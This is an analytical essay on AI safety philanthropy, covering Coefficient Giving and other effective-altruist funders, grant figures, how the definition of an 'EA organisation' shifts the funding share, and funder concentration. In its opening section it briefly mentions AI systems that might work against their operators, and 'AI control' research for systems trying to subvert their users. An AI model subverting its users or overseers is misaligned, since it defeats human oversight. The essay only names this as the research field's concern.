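# How much AI safety philanthropy goes to the effective-altruist network, and whether that is a problem

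## What is AI safety philanthropy, and who are its effective-altruist funders?

AI safety philanthropy is private charitable money meant to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field worry about AI systems that work against the people who run them or help somebody make a biological weapon, and about companies racing each other too fast to take precautions. Most of the money pays for researchers' time and computing power. For example, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on "AI control" (getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is trying to subvert its users). Epoch AI, which tracks how fast the technology is advancing, is expected to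 receive $68 million over three years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to draw leading mathematicians into safety work.

Grants used to be much smaller. In 2019 the same funder gave $250,000 to some students connected with Stanford who thought there should be a summer programme for software engineers moving into AI safety. The programme's first class had five fellows. It became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which now runs cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, uses this example in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) to show how the effects of early grants can grow over time. He also discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December.

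Most of what technology billionaires give in connection with AI falls outside the definition. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists safety donors alongside Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, who pay for AI-powered disease research, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who with his wife donates computing capacity to scientists. It also includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who put $14 million into a study of unconditional cash payments. These may all be good causes, but none of them aims to prevent an AI catastrophe, and including them in a total for "AI philanthropy" makes the safety donors look far less important in their own field than they are.

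Within that field, most of the identifiable money has come from a few donors connected with effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement, about 15 years old, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good per dollar or per hour, and then act on what they find. It is also a social scene with its own conferences, job boards and shared ways of thinking. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists empiricism, impartiality and in some cases technocracy among EA's values. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

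A typical effective-altruist grant funds work unrelated to computers. One recent grant provided $6.3 million for Helen Keller International to give infants in Burkina Faso two doses a year of azithromycin, an antibiotic. Mass treatment with the drug had cut child mortality by roughly 14% in a large randomised trial, and the charity keeps costs down by adding the doses to campaigns that already hand out vitamin A.

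Effective altruists are divided over longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is one of our most important moral tasks because far more people may live in the centuries ahead than are alive today. If that is right, even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction is worth a great deal. A longtermist donor might fund work on the danger from mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise these hypothetical organisms, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team has worked on this danger.

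Much of the early money for AI safety came from people who reasoned this way. The philosophy matters less now, because anyone who expects extremely powerful AI within a few years has enough reason to worry about people alive today. Coefficient Giving, for example, explains its faster spending on AI by how soon such systems may arrive, without appealing to the interests of distant generations.

### From charity evaluator to AI funder

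The biggest funder of AI safety grew out of an organisation that compared charities. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to work out which charities achieved the most per dollar and to publish their reasoning. Four years later, Cari Tuna left her job as a Wall Street Journal reporter to give away the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz, now her husband, had made as a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India, she spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom told her to fund causes she was passionate about. She rejected that advice, reasoning that if most donors come from wealthy and healthy surroundings, giving by passion will keep missing the people who most need help.

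Tuna and Moskovitz set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. That year Tuna joined GiveWell's board, and Good Ventures made substantial grants to GiveWell's top-rated charities. In June 2012 Karnofsky announced that the two organisations would act as a single team. Their collaboration led to GiveWell Labs, which looked at causes well beyond GiveWell's usual proven health programmes and was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. According to The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, the couple had by then narrowed their interests to four areas: US policy, international aid, science, and global catastrophic risks, which included AI.

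Elon Musk made the first large gift in the field in January 2015, when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, to fund research grants on AI safety. Tuna and Moskovitz gave the institute about $1 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell and recommended its best-known early AI grant, $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit laboratory and is now one of the companies whose systems safety researchers worry about.

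Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in its $124 million funding round of 2021. Forbes India valued that stake at an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025, to put any large return back into philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no stake in OpenAI.

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, and that outsiders tended to treat the two as the same thing. The leadership wanted a name that would make other rich people feel welcome. Its programmes became funds that several donors can join.

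Good Ventures still supplies roughly four-fifths of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. Berger's letter reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025. Other donors contributed over $200 million of that, more than double what they gave the year before. The AI grants may depend on Good Ventures even more heavily. The two large pooled funds that Coefficient Giving (2025) cited as evidence of its new direction are for lead poisoning and for economic growth and scientific progress, and Forbes India links those funds to outside billionaires such as Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

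### The funders and whose money they spend

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, although Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through it. Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, does the investigating and recommends almost all of the couple's grants. Its AI funding goes to technical research, security, policy, and "field-building", which means recruiting and training people. The largest AI safety grant it has approved is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and diversifies its grants.

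The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019, and its money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of its grants go to reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Tallinn is more willing than most donors to name the restrictions he wants: certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive uses of AI, for instance in healthcare.

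The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is one of the smaller funders. It accepts donations from the public and makes grants of about $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It suits people who want to try research for a few months without institutional support. The LTFF started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and belongs to a group of funds called EA Funds. The Centre has now acquired EA Funds, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo from the charity Giving What We Can (Moore, 2026).

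Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise wealthy donors. Most of the money it moves comes from those donors, who give on its recommendation. It also runs its own funds, including a Frontier AI Fund and a Digital Minds Fund. Longview is not wholly separate from Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant funder, which supplied some of its early operating money.

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, appears to give mostly from its own capital and also makes for-profit investments. Within AI, it supports work against misuse, work on cooperation between advanced AI systems, and research on AI welfare (whether an AI system could have interests that matter morally). The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, set it up in 2023 to make fast grants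 for time-sensitive opportunities.

The Future of Life Institute, which received Musk's gift, is also a funder, and people disagree about whether it belongs on this list. Its founders and early supporters tie it to the EA network, since Tallinn co-founded it and Tuna and Moskovitz supported it early on. But it does not call itself effective-altruist, and most of its later wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

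### How the money divides between AI and everything else

Effective altruists also fund a great deal besides AI. Tuna and Moskovitz have given $308 million to the Malaria Consortium and $206 million to Evidence Action, which runs deworming and clean-water programmes. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's grantees also campaigned for better lives for European chickens and for California to allow taller apartment buildings near train stations, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

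Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, goes further. He said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI". The Trump administration and parts of Silicon Valley were attacking the movement over AI at the time, so he had an obvious reason to emphasise its other causes. His organisation also now owns the LTFF. Still, the funding figures are good enough to check his claim roughly.

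Moore estimates that organisations in what he calls the effective giving ecosystem moved about $2 billion in 2025. Around 50% (about $1 billion) went to global health, and around 30% (about $600 million) went to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and other dangers as well as AI. AI alone received perhaps $500 million. Robinson is therefore right about 2025, when global health received about twice as much as AI.

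Moore's split is approximate. He made it from a spreadsheet that isn't public, with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His employer takes grants from Coefficient Giving. Some organisations, including Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, did not share their figures, so his figure for AI's share is probably a little low. But those two appear to have given tens of millions between them, much less than the gap of several hundred million.

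The health lead comes largely from GiveWell, though, which directed about $490 million by Moore's count, all of it to global health. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, gave at least as much to AI as to global health in 2025. Moore estimates that around 35% of its giving that year went to global health and 50% to catastrophic risks, or about $350 million and $500 million. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, and another $65 million for biosecurity. If policy grants come on top of the $351 million, the AI total could reach about $435 million.

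| | Global health | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 2025 | about $1 billion | about $500 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | about $350 million | $351 million to about $435 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, plus other grants | over $1 billion expected |

The "many years" part of the claim is well supported. The largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, and as late as 2024 Coefficient Giving's AI figure was only $168 million. Catastrophic risks overall received about 20% of the network's money that year. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) compiles a longer series from published grants. Within Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving, it shows more money for AI than in the previous five years or so and about the same for everything else. However, published grants are an unreliable measure of recent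 years. After a reader pointed out that the public database might be missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, Jacco revised the post and dropped some of his original conclusions.

Coefficient Giving's funding for both AI and health jumped in 2026. It expects to commit over $1 billion to AI this year, and the $352 million it committed in August alone slightly exceeded its total for all of 2025. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Since it also makes other health grants, health may finish the year somewhat ahead of AI. But Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Without it, AI would have been well ahead.

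GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts grants approaching or exceeding $1 billion this year, up from $418 million in 2025. That forecast already includes money from Coefficient Giving, so adding it on top would count that money twice. Without the double counting, and with the other AI funders included, the two causes could receive fairly similar amounts across the whole network in 2026, so Robinson's "much more" describes earlier years better than the year he said it.

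The two budgets are also partly linked. Coefficient Giving brought its health spending forward largely because it expects more money later, from Good Ventures and others, and much of that money depends on what it calls "extremely volatile assets". A secondary reason was that if AI arrives safely and makes the world much richer, there may be less need for health charity afterwards. The organisation has also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a bednet charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

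A billion dollars also gives a funder a larger role in AI safety than in global health. The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies have worked in global health at large scale for many years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that this field has a deeper philanthropic ecosystem than many of the others Coefficient Giving works in, but says it still wants the field to depend less on any single funder, itself included. AI safety has no other funder comparable to the Gates Foundation, so the same billion makes Coefficient Giving by far the biggest donor in the field.

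## What counts as an effective-altruist organisation, and what is a disproportionate share?

Effective altruism has no membership list. It also has no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, according to Khaleej Times. One man at the movement's New York conference in October 2026 called it "values-based" and "not an identity-based movement". The lack of formal membership makes it difficult to add up grants to effective-altruist organisations, because any percentage depends on which organisations are counted.

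People use three tests to decide whether an organisation is effective-altruist, often without saying which. Under the label test, an organisation counts if it uses the effective-altruist name or publicly describes itself as part of the movement ("EA-branded"). Under the ties test, an organisation also counts if its founders, staff or recruitment connect it to the movement (the "EA network"). Under the money test, it counts if it takes grants from a funder in that network ("EA-funded").

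### Five organisations under the three tests

| | Uses the label? | Tied by people or history? | Takes the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR | No | Yes | Yes, though how much is unclear |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Disputed | Yes, early on |
| OpenAI's non-profit, in 2017 | No | Partly | Yes, $30 million |
| Malaria Consortium | No | No obvious ties | Yes, $308 million |

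The Centre for Effective Altruism is easy to classify as an effective-altruist organisation, but METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, is much harder. Beth Barnes formed it in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes METR's mission as developing scientific methods for assessing catastrophic risks, and quotes its president saying it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being".

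Arvinte (2026), in *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI*, describes the same organisation, METR, by its staff's ties to effective altruism. The article, which is in Romanian and relays a hostile New York Post report, says that Barnes got involved in effective altruism at university, that three of her colleagues came from one Oxford research group with strong links to the movement, and that another, Ajeya Cotra, is an important organiser in the movement. Cotra also worked at Coefficient Giving until 2025. A METR official conceded to the Post that the organisation overlaps a lot with effective altruism, but said its employees hold a range of views. I see no contradiction between the two descriptions.

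The money is harder to classify than the people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has allocated up to $752,000 to METR since it began. In 2022 Coefficient Giving gave about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, but the official said none of that paid for METR's operations. METR announced $71 million of new commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The fund's contribution equals about 1% of that. If 1% were enough to make an organisation EA-funded, almost every organisation would count. Someone would have to choose a higher threshold, and whether METR met it would depend on who supplied the $71 million.

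A rule that an EA-funded organisation must get most of its operating money from the network's big funder would exclude GiveWell, which Transformer calls a flagship of the movement. GiveWell (2017) caps the support it takes from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. The rule would also leave out the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has committed to the charities GiveWell recommends, because that money pays for other organisations' work.

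In its early days, the Future of Life Institute got about ten times as much money from Musk as from Tuna and Moskovitz, so it could as easily be called Musk-funded as effective-altruist. Forbes India writes that OpenAI was founded partly on effective-altruist principles, but few people would call it an effective-altruist organisation today. A grant from 2017 is weak evidence that an organisation is effective-altruist in 2026.

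### Why the money test is circular

The Malaria Consortium isn't an AI safety group, but it is the clearest example of the problem with the money test. Coefficient Giving chose it because the evidence for its programmes was good. Its chief executive remembers that "the amount of data they asked from us was huge". Because of that choice, the money test counts the malaria charity as one of the largest effective-altruist organisations in the world.

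The money test can't tell us whether Coefficient Giving favours its own circle, because it counts every organisation the funder supports as effective-altruist. If Coefficient Giving dropped every grantee with any link to the movement and gave its whole budget to Catholic universities, 100% of its grants would still count as going to effective-altruist organisations.

It does measure how many organisations depend on these funders, which matters for some questions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. The forum published an open letter on "embedded evaluators" (outsiders who would check safety from inside AI companies) and said that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman objects that many of the forum's members belong to an ecosystem that grew on effective-altruist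 money. If the worry is that an evaluator might hesitate to upset a donor, it is reasonable to ask who the donors are. But this worry is about funder concentration, and it doesn't show that the donors passed over better evaluators from outside their circle.

Bak-Coleman also uses the ties test, and one of his examples shows its weakness. Page Hedley, who runs a forum member called Guidelight, used to direct the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. He was also a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a research fellow at Georgetown University. The test could therefore class Guidelight as an effective-altruist, OpenAI or Georgetown organisation.

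It is also unclear where the network ends. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes a neighbouring movement called rationalism, which formed online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far smarter than people might kill everyone. The two movements share many members and ideas. Whether a rationalist research group belongs to the EA network is a judgement call, and people will make it differently depending on whether they want a large or small total.

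Despite these problems, the ties test best suits the question of favouritism, because people who favour their own circle do so through acquaintance and shared outlook, whatever an organisation calls itself. Anyone using the test should publish the list of organisations and explain why each one is included.

### Why labels are unreliable

Anybody can check what an organisation calls itself, so the label test looks more objective, but people have strong reasons to avoid the name. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once the movement's most famous donor, went to prison for fraud. More recently, the Trump administration has used the name as an insult.

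Cari Tuna, whose family fortune pays for most of the network's grants, told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". She still picks causes by the standard effective-altruist method, which is to ask how many people a problem affects, how few others are working on it, and whether philanthropy could make progress on it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he isn't part of the effective-altruist movement. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told Wired that she doesn't identify with the terminology and that effective altruism is "a bit of an outdated term". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's online forum, points out alongside her remark that she is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. She has since been more careful, comparing herself to people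 who overlap with a political ideology but have no political affiliation.

Anthropic's other ties to effective altruism are easy to find. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei has signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of his income to effective charities, and that his co-founder Ben Mann published a post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective-altruist conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. These ties don't prove that Amodei secretly considers himself an effective altruist, since people leave movements and can give to charity without joining one. But a researcher who relied on what Anthropic's leaders call themselves would miss nearly all of these connections.

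Opponents apply the effective-altruist label more broadly than insiders do. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo in which a Trump political adviser lists Dario Amodei among the people who "built" the network. Some effective altruists dislike insiders' retreat from the label. In a discussion under *Neel Nanda's quick takes* on the movement's forum, one commenter asked for "a few higher status people" to say they still identify with the movement.

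There is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's change of name belongs on this list. Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, says that it wanted to stand apart from Good Ventures and that people often confused it with better-known organisations. Some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it was George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The word "open" also fit less well than it had in 2014, when the staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert, a practice they gave up as the organisation grew.

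These reasons don't mention effective altruism. The omission proves little, because an organisation that wanted distance from the movement might well not say so. But the old name didn't mention effective altruism either, so the change didn't remove a reference to it. Staff also told effective altruists at the time that the relationship was unchanged and that grants to groups like the Centre for Effective Altruism would continue. Arvinte calls the rebranding hasty, but the leadership debated it in February 2025 and didn't announce it until that November.

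If ten organisations avoid the label by deleting a sentence about effective altruism from their websites, the EA-branded share of the money falls, even though the same people are doing the same work with the same grants.

### How the share moves with the test

Suppose donors give $100 million to AI safety in a year. EA-branded groups get $5 million, unbranded groups in the EA network get $45 million, universities get $30 million and think tanks get $20 million. Only some of the universities and think tanks take money from EA-network funders, and only some of those rely on it for most of their safety work.

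| Recipients ($ million) | Total | Label test | Ties test | Money test, any grant | Money test, at least half the safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA-branded groups | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unbranded network groups | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| Universities | 30 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| Think tanks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| **"EA share"** | **100** | **5%** | **50%** | **90%** | **60%** |

A defender of the movement can say that effective-altruist organisations get 5% of the money, and a critic can say they get 90%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly and agree about where every dollar went, but they define "effective-altruist organisation" differently. The result of the ties test also depends on what counts as a tie. If the test includes any university laboratory whose head once went through an effective-altruist training programme, another $15 million might be counted, raising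 the share from 50% to 65%.

### Disproportionate compared with what?

Even if everyone accepts the 50% figure, that doesn't make it too much. A share is disproportionate only relative to some other share, and people might have at least four comparisons in mind.

The simplest benchmark is the network's share of the people working in the field. If 40% of AI safety researchers belong to the network and it gets 50% of the money, it gets a quarter more than its headcount would suggest. This comparison could reveal that outsiders are doing the same jobs with less support. However, the funders helped to create the workforce used as the benchmark. Coefficient Giving says that in the early years it mainly funded "talent pipelines" and young research centres, and MATS, the training programme it backed in 2019, now supplies a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies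 and government institutes. If a funder recruited only from its own network for ten years, the network's members would fill the field, and its grants to them would look proportional. Headcounts also ignore differences in cost, since an experiment on a large AI model needs far more computing power than a policy paper.

Donors presumably care more about useful output. If the network produced 60% of the valuable work with 50% of the money, one could argue that it was underfunded. But there is no agreed measure of valuable work. Counting citations favours academics, and the experts one might ask often belong to the network. Output also depends on past funding, so a group that has had large grants for years should have more to show than one that never got any. Useful output can also take a long time to appear. In 2019 MATS was still a side project run by a few students, and a donor judging strictly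 by output might reasonably have funded somebody else.

A deeper problem with using output is that a sensible donor asks what the next dollar will achieve, which can differ a lot from what the average dollar achieved. The best laboratory in the field may be unable to hire any faster, while a mediocre one needs $200,000 to finish an important experiment. In that case the money should go to the mediocre laboratory. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to move money around until an extra dollar does about the same amount of good everywhere. A donor who did this perfectly would have no reason to fund anyone in proportion to their past output.

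The most direct check on favouritism is to compare the network's share of the money with its share of the strong proposals. If the network writes half of the strong proposals and gets half of the money, the grantmakers are probably treating applicants evenly, but if it gets nine-tenths, something is wrong. The funder's own staff normally decide which proposals are strong, however, so any bias they have would affect the benchmark as much as the grants. Outside reviewers could rescore accepted and rejected proposals without seeing the names. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so reviewers would have plenty of material.

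Even a blind review would miss people who never applied because they didn't know the fund existed or assumed they had no chance. It would also miss grants that began without an application. Berger writes that for many of Coefficient Giving's best grants, across all its causes, staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less incubate the organisation. Who staff think of recruiting may therefore matter more than how they score proposals.

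The last comparison is with other young fields of philanthropy. If one donor usually dominates a new field and mostly funds people it knows, AI safety may just be going through a normal stage. Berger's example is the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing. In the early and mid-2010s many academics thought zoning rules made homes too expensive, but hardly anyone was organising around the issue, so a few small grants made his organisation the movement's biggest funder. He also mentions Ed Scott, a donor who helped start the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

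These examples show that a single donor can matter a great deal early on without any wrongdoing. They are much weaker evidence on whether the recipients came from the donor's own circle. The housing example also involves Coefficient Giving, so it may reflect how that funder works more than how young fields work. Coefficient Giving's fund against lead poisoning, another neglected cause, raised over $125 million from a dozen partners, so a small field doesn't have to rely on one donor. Being a young field is also becoming a weaker justification for AI safety's reliance on one donor. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015, and its technical safety team alone gave $157 million in 2025, so the field is no longer at the stage of a few housing campaigners who needed money for their first conference.

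## How much of the money comes from effective-altruist funders?

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of traceable AI safety philanthropy in 2025 and, if current plans hold, will supply a little over half in 2026. Most of the rest comes from other funders in the EA network. But people close to the network compiled the lists behind these percentages, and the percentages are much lower when the total includes government and company spending.

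### When the field was small

AI safety received little funding until recently. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, collects early estimates of about $9 million of spending in 2017, about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019, and $10 million to $50 million in 2020.

McAleese made his own count from the grant databases that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and a few other funds publish. He counted only work on risks from advanced AI, excluding grants on privacy, fairness, disinformation or job losses. By his count, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its total giving. Its average AI safety grant was $1.67 million but the median was $257,000, so a small number of very large grants made up much of the total.

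For 2023, he puts AI safety funding at about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The LTFF figure rests on his estimate that two-thirds of its grants concerned AI. Together the three gave about $80 million, 57% of it from Open Philanthropy.

In 2023 SFF gave about two-thirds as much to AI safety as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but by 2025 it gave less than a tenth as much. The ratio fell because Coefficient Giving grew enormously, while SFF's giving across all causes stayed roughly level at $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The extreme concentration of 2025 is therefore fairly new, although the change may be smaller than it looks, because McAleese could only count grants that had reached a public database.

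### The current figures

The best recent source is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a platform where donors fund publicly proposed projects, so the bulletin's table includes it as a small funder. Manifund describes many of the bulletin's numbers as best guesses from public information.

Several names in the table are new. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Astralis Foundation pools donors' money, mostly for work in Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons is a joint grant round that began in July 2026, in which several donors share one set of evaluators. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and his wife Wendy. BlueDot Impact trains people for AI safety work and began making grants at scale this year. The German technology investor Jan Beckers pays for the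 GTR AI Safety Fund. EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place, so the two funds share a row.

Each funder's share is its giving divided by the column total. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares, and it ranges from near 0 when there are many small funders to 10,000 when there is only one.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share | Squared | 2026, expected ($m) | Share | Squared |
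|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 5,218 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 112 | 200 | 10.8% | 117 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5.3% | 28 | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | – | 100 | 5.4% | 29 |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 38 | 64 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | 6 |
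| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 7 | 40 | 2.2% | 5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 3 | 20 | 1.1% | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 0 | 11 | 0.6% | under 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | – | 10 | 0.5% | under 1 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 1 | 8 | 0.4% | under 1 |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | under 1 | 4 | 0.2% | under 1 |
| **Total** | **566** | | **about 5,400** | **1,852** | | **about 3,300** |

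The 2025 column is the more reliable of the two, but Coefficient Giving's $409 million is uncertain. Manifund added $324 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund to $85 million from its fund for catastrophic risks in general, and some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. Counting only the AI fund lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 67% and the HHI to about 4,800. Using about $435 million, the highest plausible figure for its AI giving, raises them to 73% and about 5,600.

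SFF's figure is slightly too high for a similar reason. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts about 86% of SFF's 2025 money in AI. Its compiler sorted 89 recommended organisations by looking at their websites. Correcting for this moves Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point. "About 70%" is a fair summary for 2025, and the table includes decimals only so that readers can check the sums.

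### How solid is the forecast for 2026?

The 2026 result depends mostly on Manifund's figure of $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, which comes from Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* (2026). Muehlhauser works at Coefficient Giving and wrote the post in May to recruit colleagues. He expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures that year, plus more from dozens of other donors his organisation advises.

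Muehlhauser was recruiting when he made his forecast, so he had some reason to mention a big number. Two months earlier, Coefficient Giving's chief executive had warned in a letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations that would need large sums only later. But Muehlhauser's forecast has held up well so far. In September, Coefficient Giving expected to give more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building. If that excludes policy grants and other donors' money, $1 billion is too low. At $1.2 billion, the share would be 58%.

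The other funders' 2026 figures are less certain. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* instead estimated about $350 million for the year by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Using that estimate in the current table would lower Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 50%.

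Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, including animal welfare. Astralis wrote in a job advertisement that it planned to "mobilize" about $100 million, which might mean raising money rather than granting it. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI grants. Without the OpenAI Foundation's row, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% and the HHI about 4,200. Concentration will probably fall in 2026, but much of the expected fall depends on money that these organisations have not yet publicly accounted for.

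### One funder or one network?

The EA network as a whole has a larger share than Coefficient Giving alone. If the network includes every funder with a 2025 figure except Schmidt Sciences, it gave 98% of that year's total. The share is 88% under a narrower definition that also excludes SFF, Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, whose donors and managers have looser ties to effective altruism.

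Under the same broad definition, the share for 2026 is about 85%, since the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the GTR fund would fall outside it. Astralis is hard to classify, and excluding it too would lower the share to about 79%. According to Manifund, Astralis has well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant, and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

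Some of these funders also spend the same family's money. Jaan Tallinn used to be the only donor to SFF's rounds, but Dustin Moskovitz joined him in the main 2026 round and paid $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. Lightcone Commons also tentatively listed Moskovitz as a first-round donor of about $5 million. Together with the $1 billion from Good Ventures, these sums bring the Moskovitz-Tuna fortune's share of the 2026 total to 56%. Tallinn, probably the field's best-known other donor, accounts for about $44 million through SFF and Lightcone Commons, or a little over 2%.

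Who judges the proposals matters as well as who provides the money. SFF's part-time recommenders and Coefficient Giving's staff judge proposals separately, so an applicant rejected by one group can still persuade the other. Applicants are less protected against problems with Moskovitz's finances than the number of funders suggests, but they are better protected against one programme officer's taste.

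### Is this a monopoly?

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure competition. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission class a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The HHI for AI safety philanthropy was about three times that level in 2025 and should still be well above it in 2026.

The comparison is loose. Regulators worry that a dominant company will charge customers more or, if it is a dominant buyer (a monopsony), pay its suppliers less. A donor isn't trying to profit from its grantees. It might still push salaries down or shape what people work on, but the HHI doesn't measure either effect.

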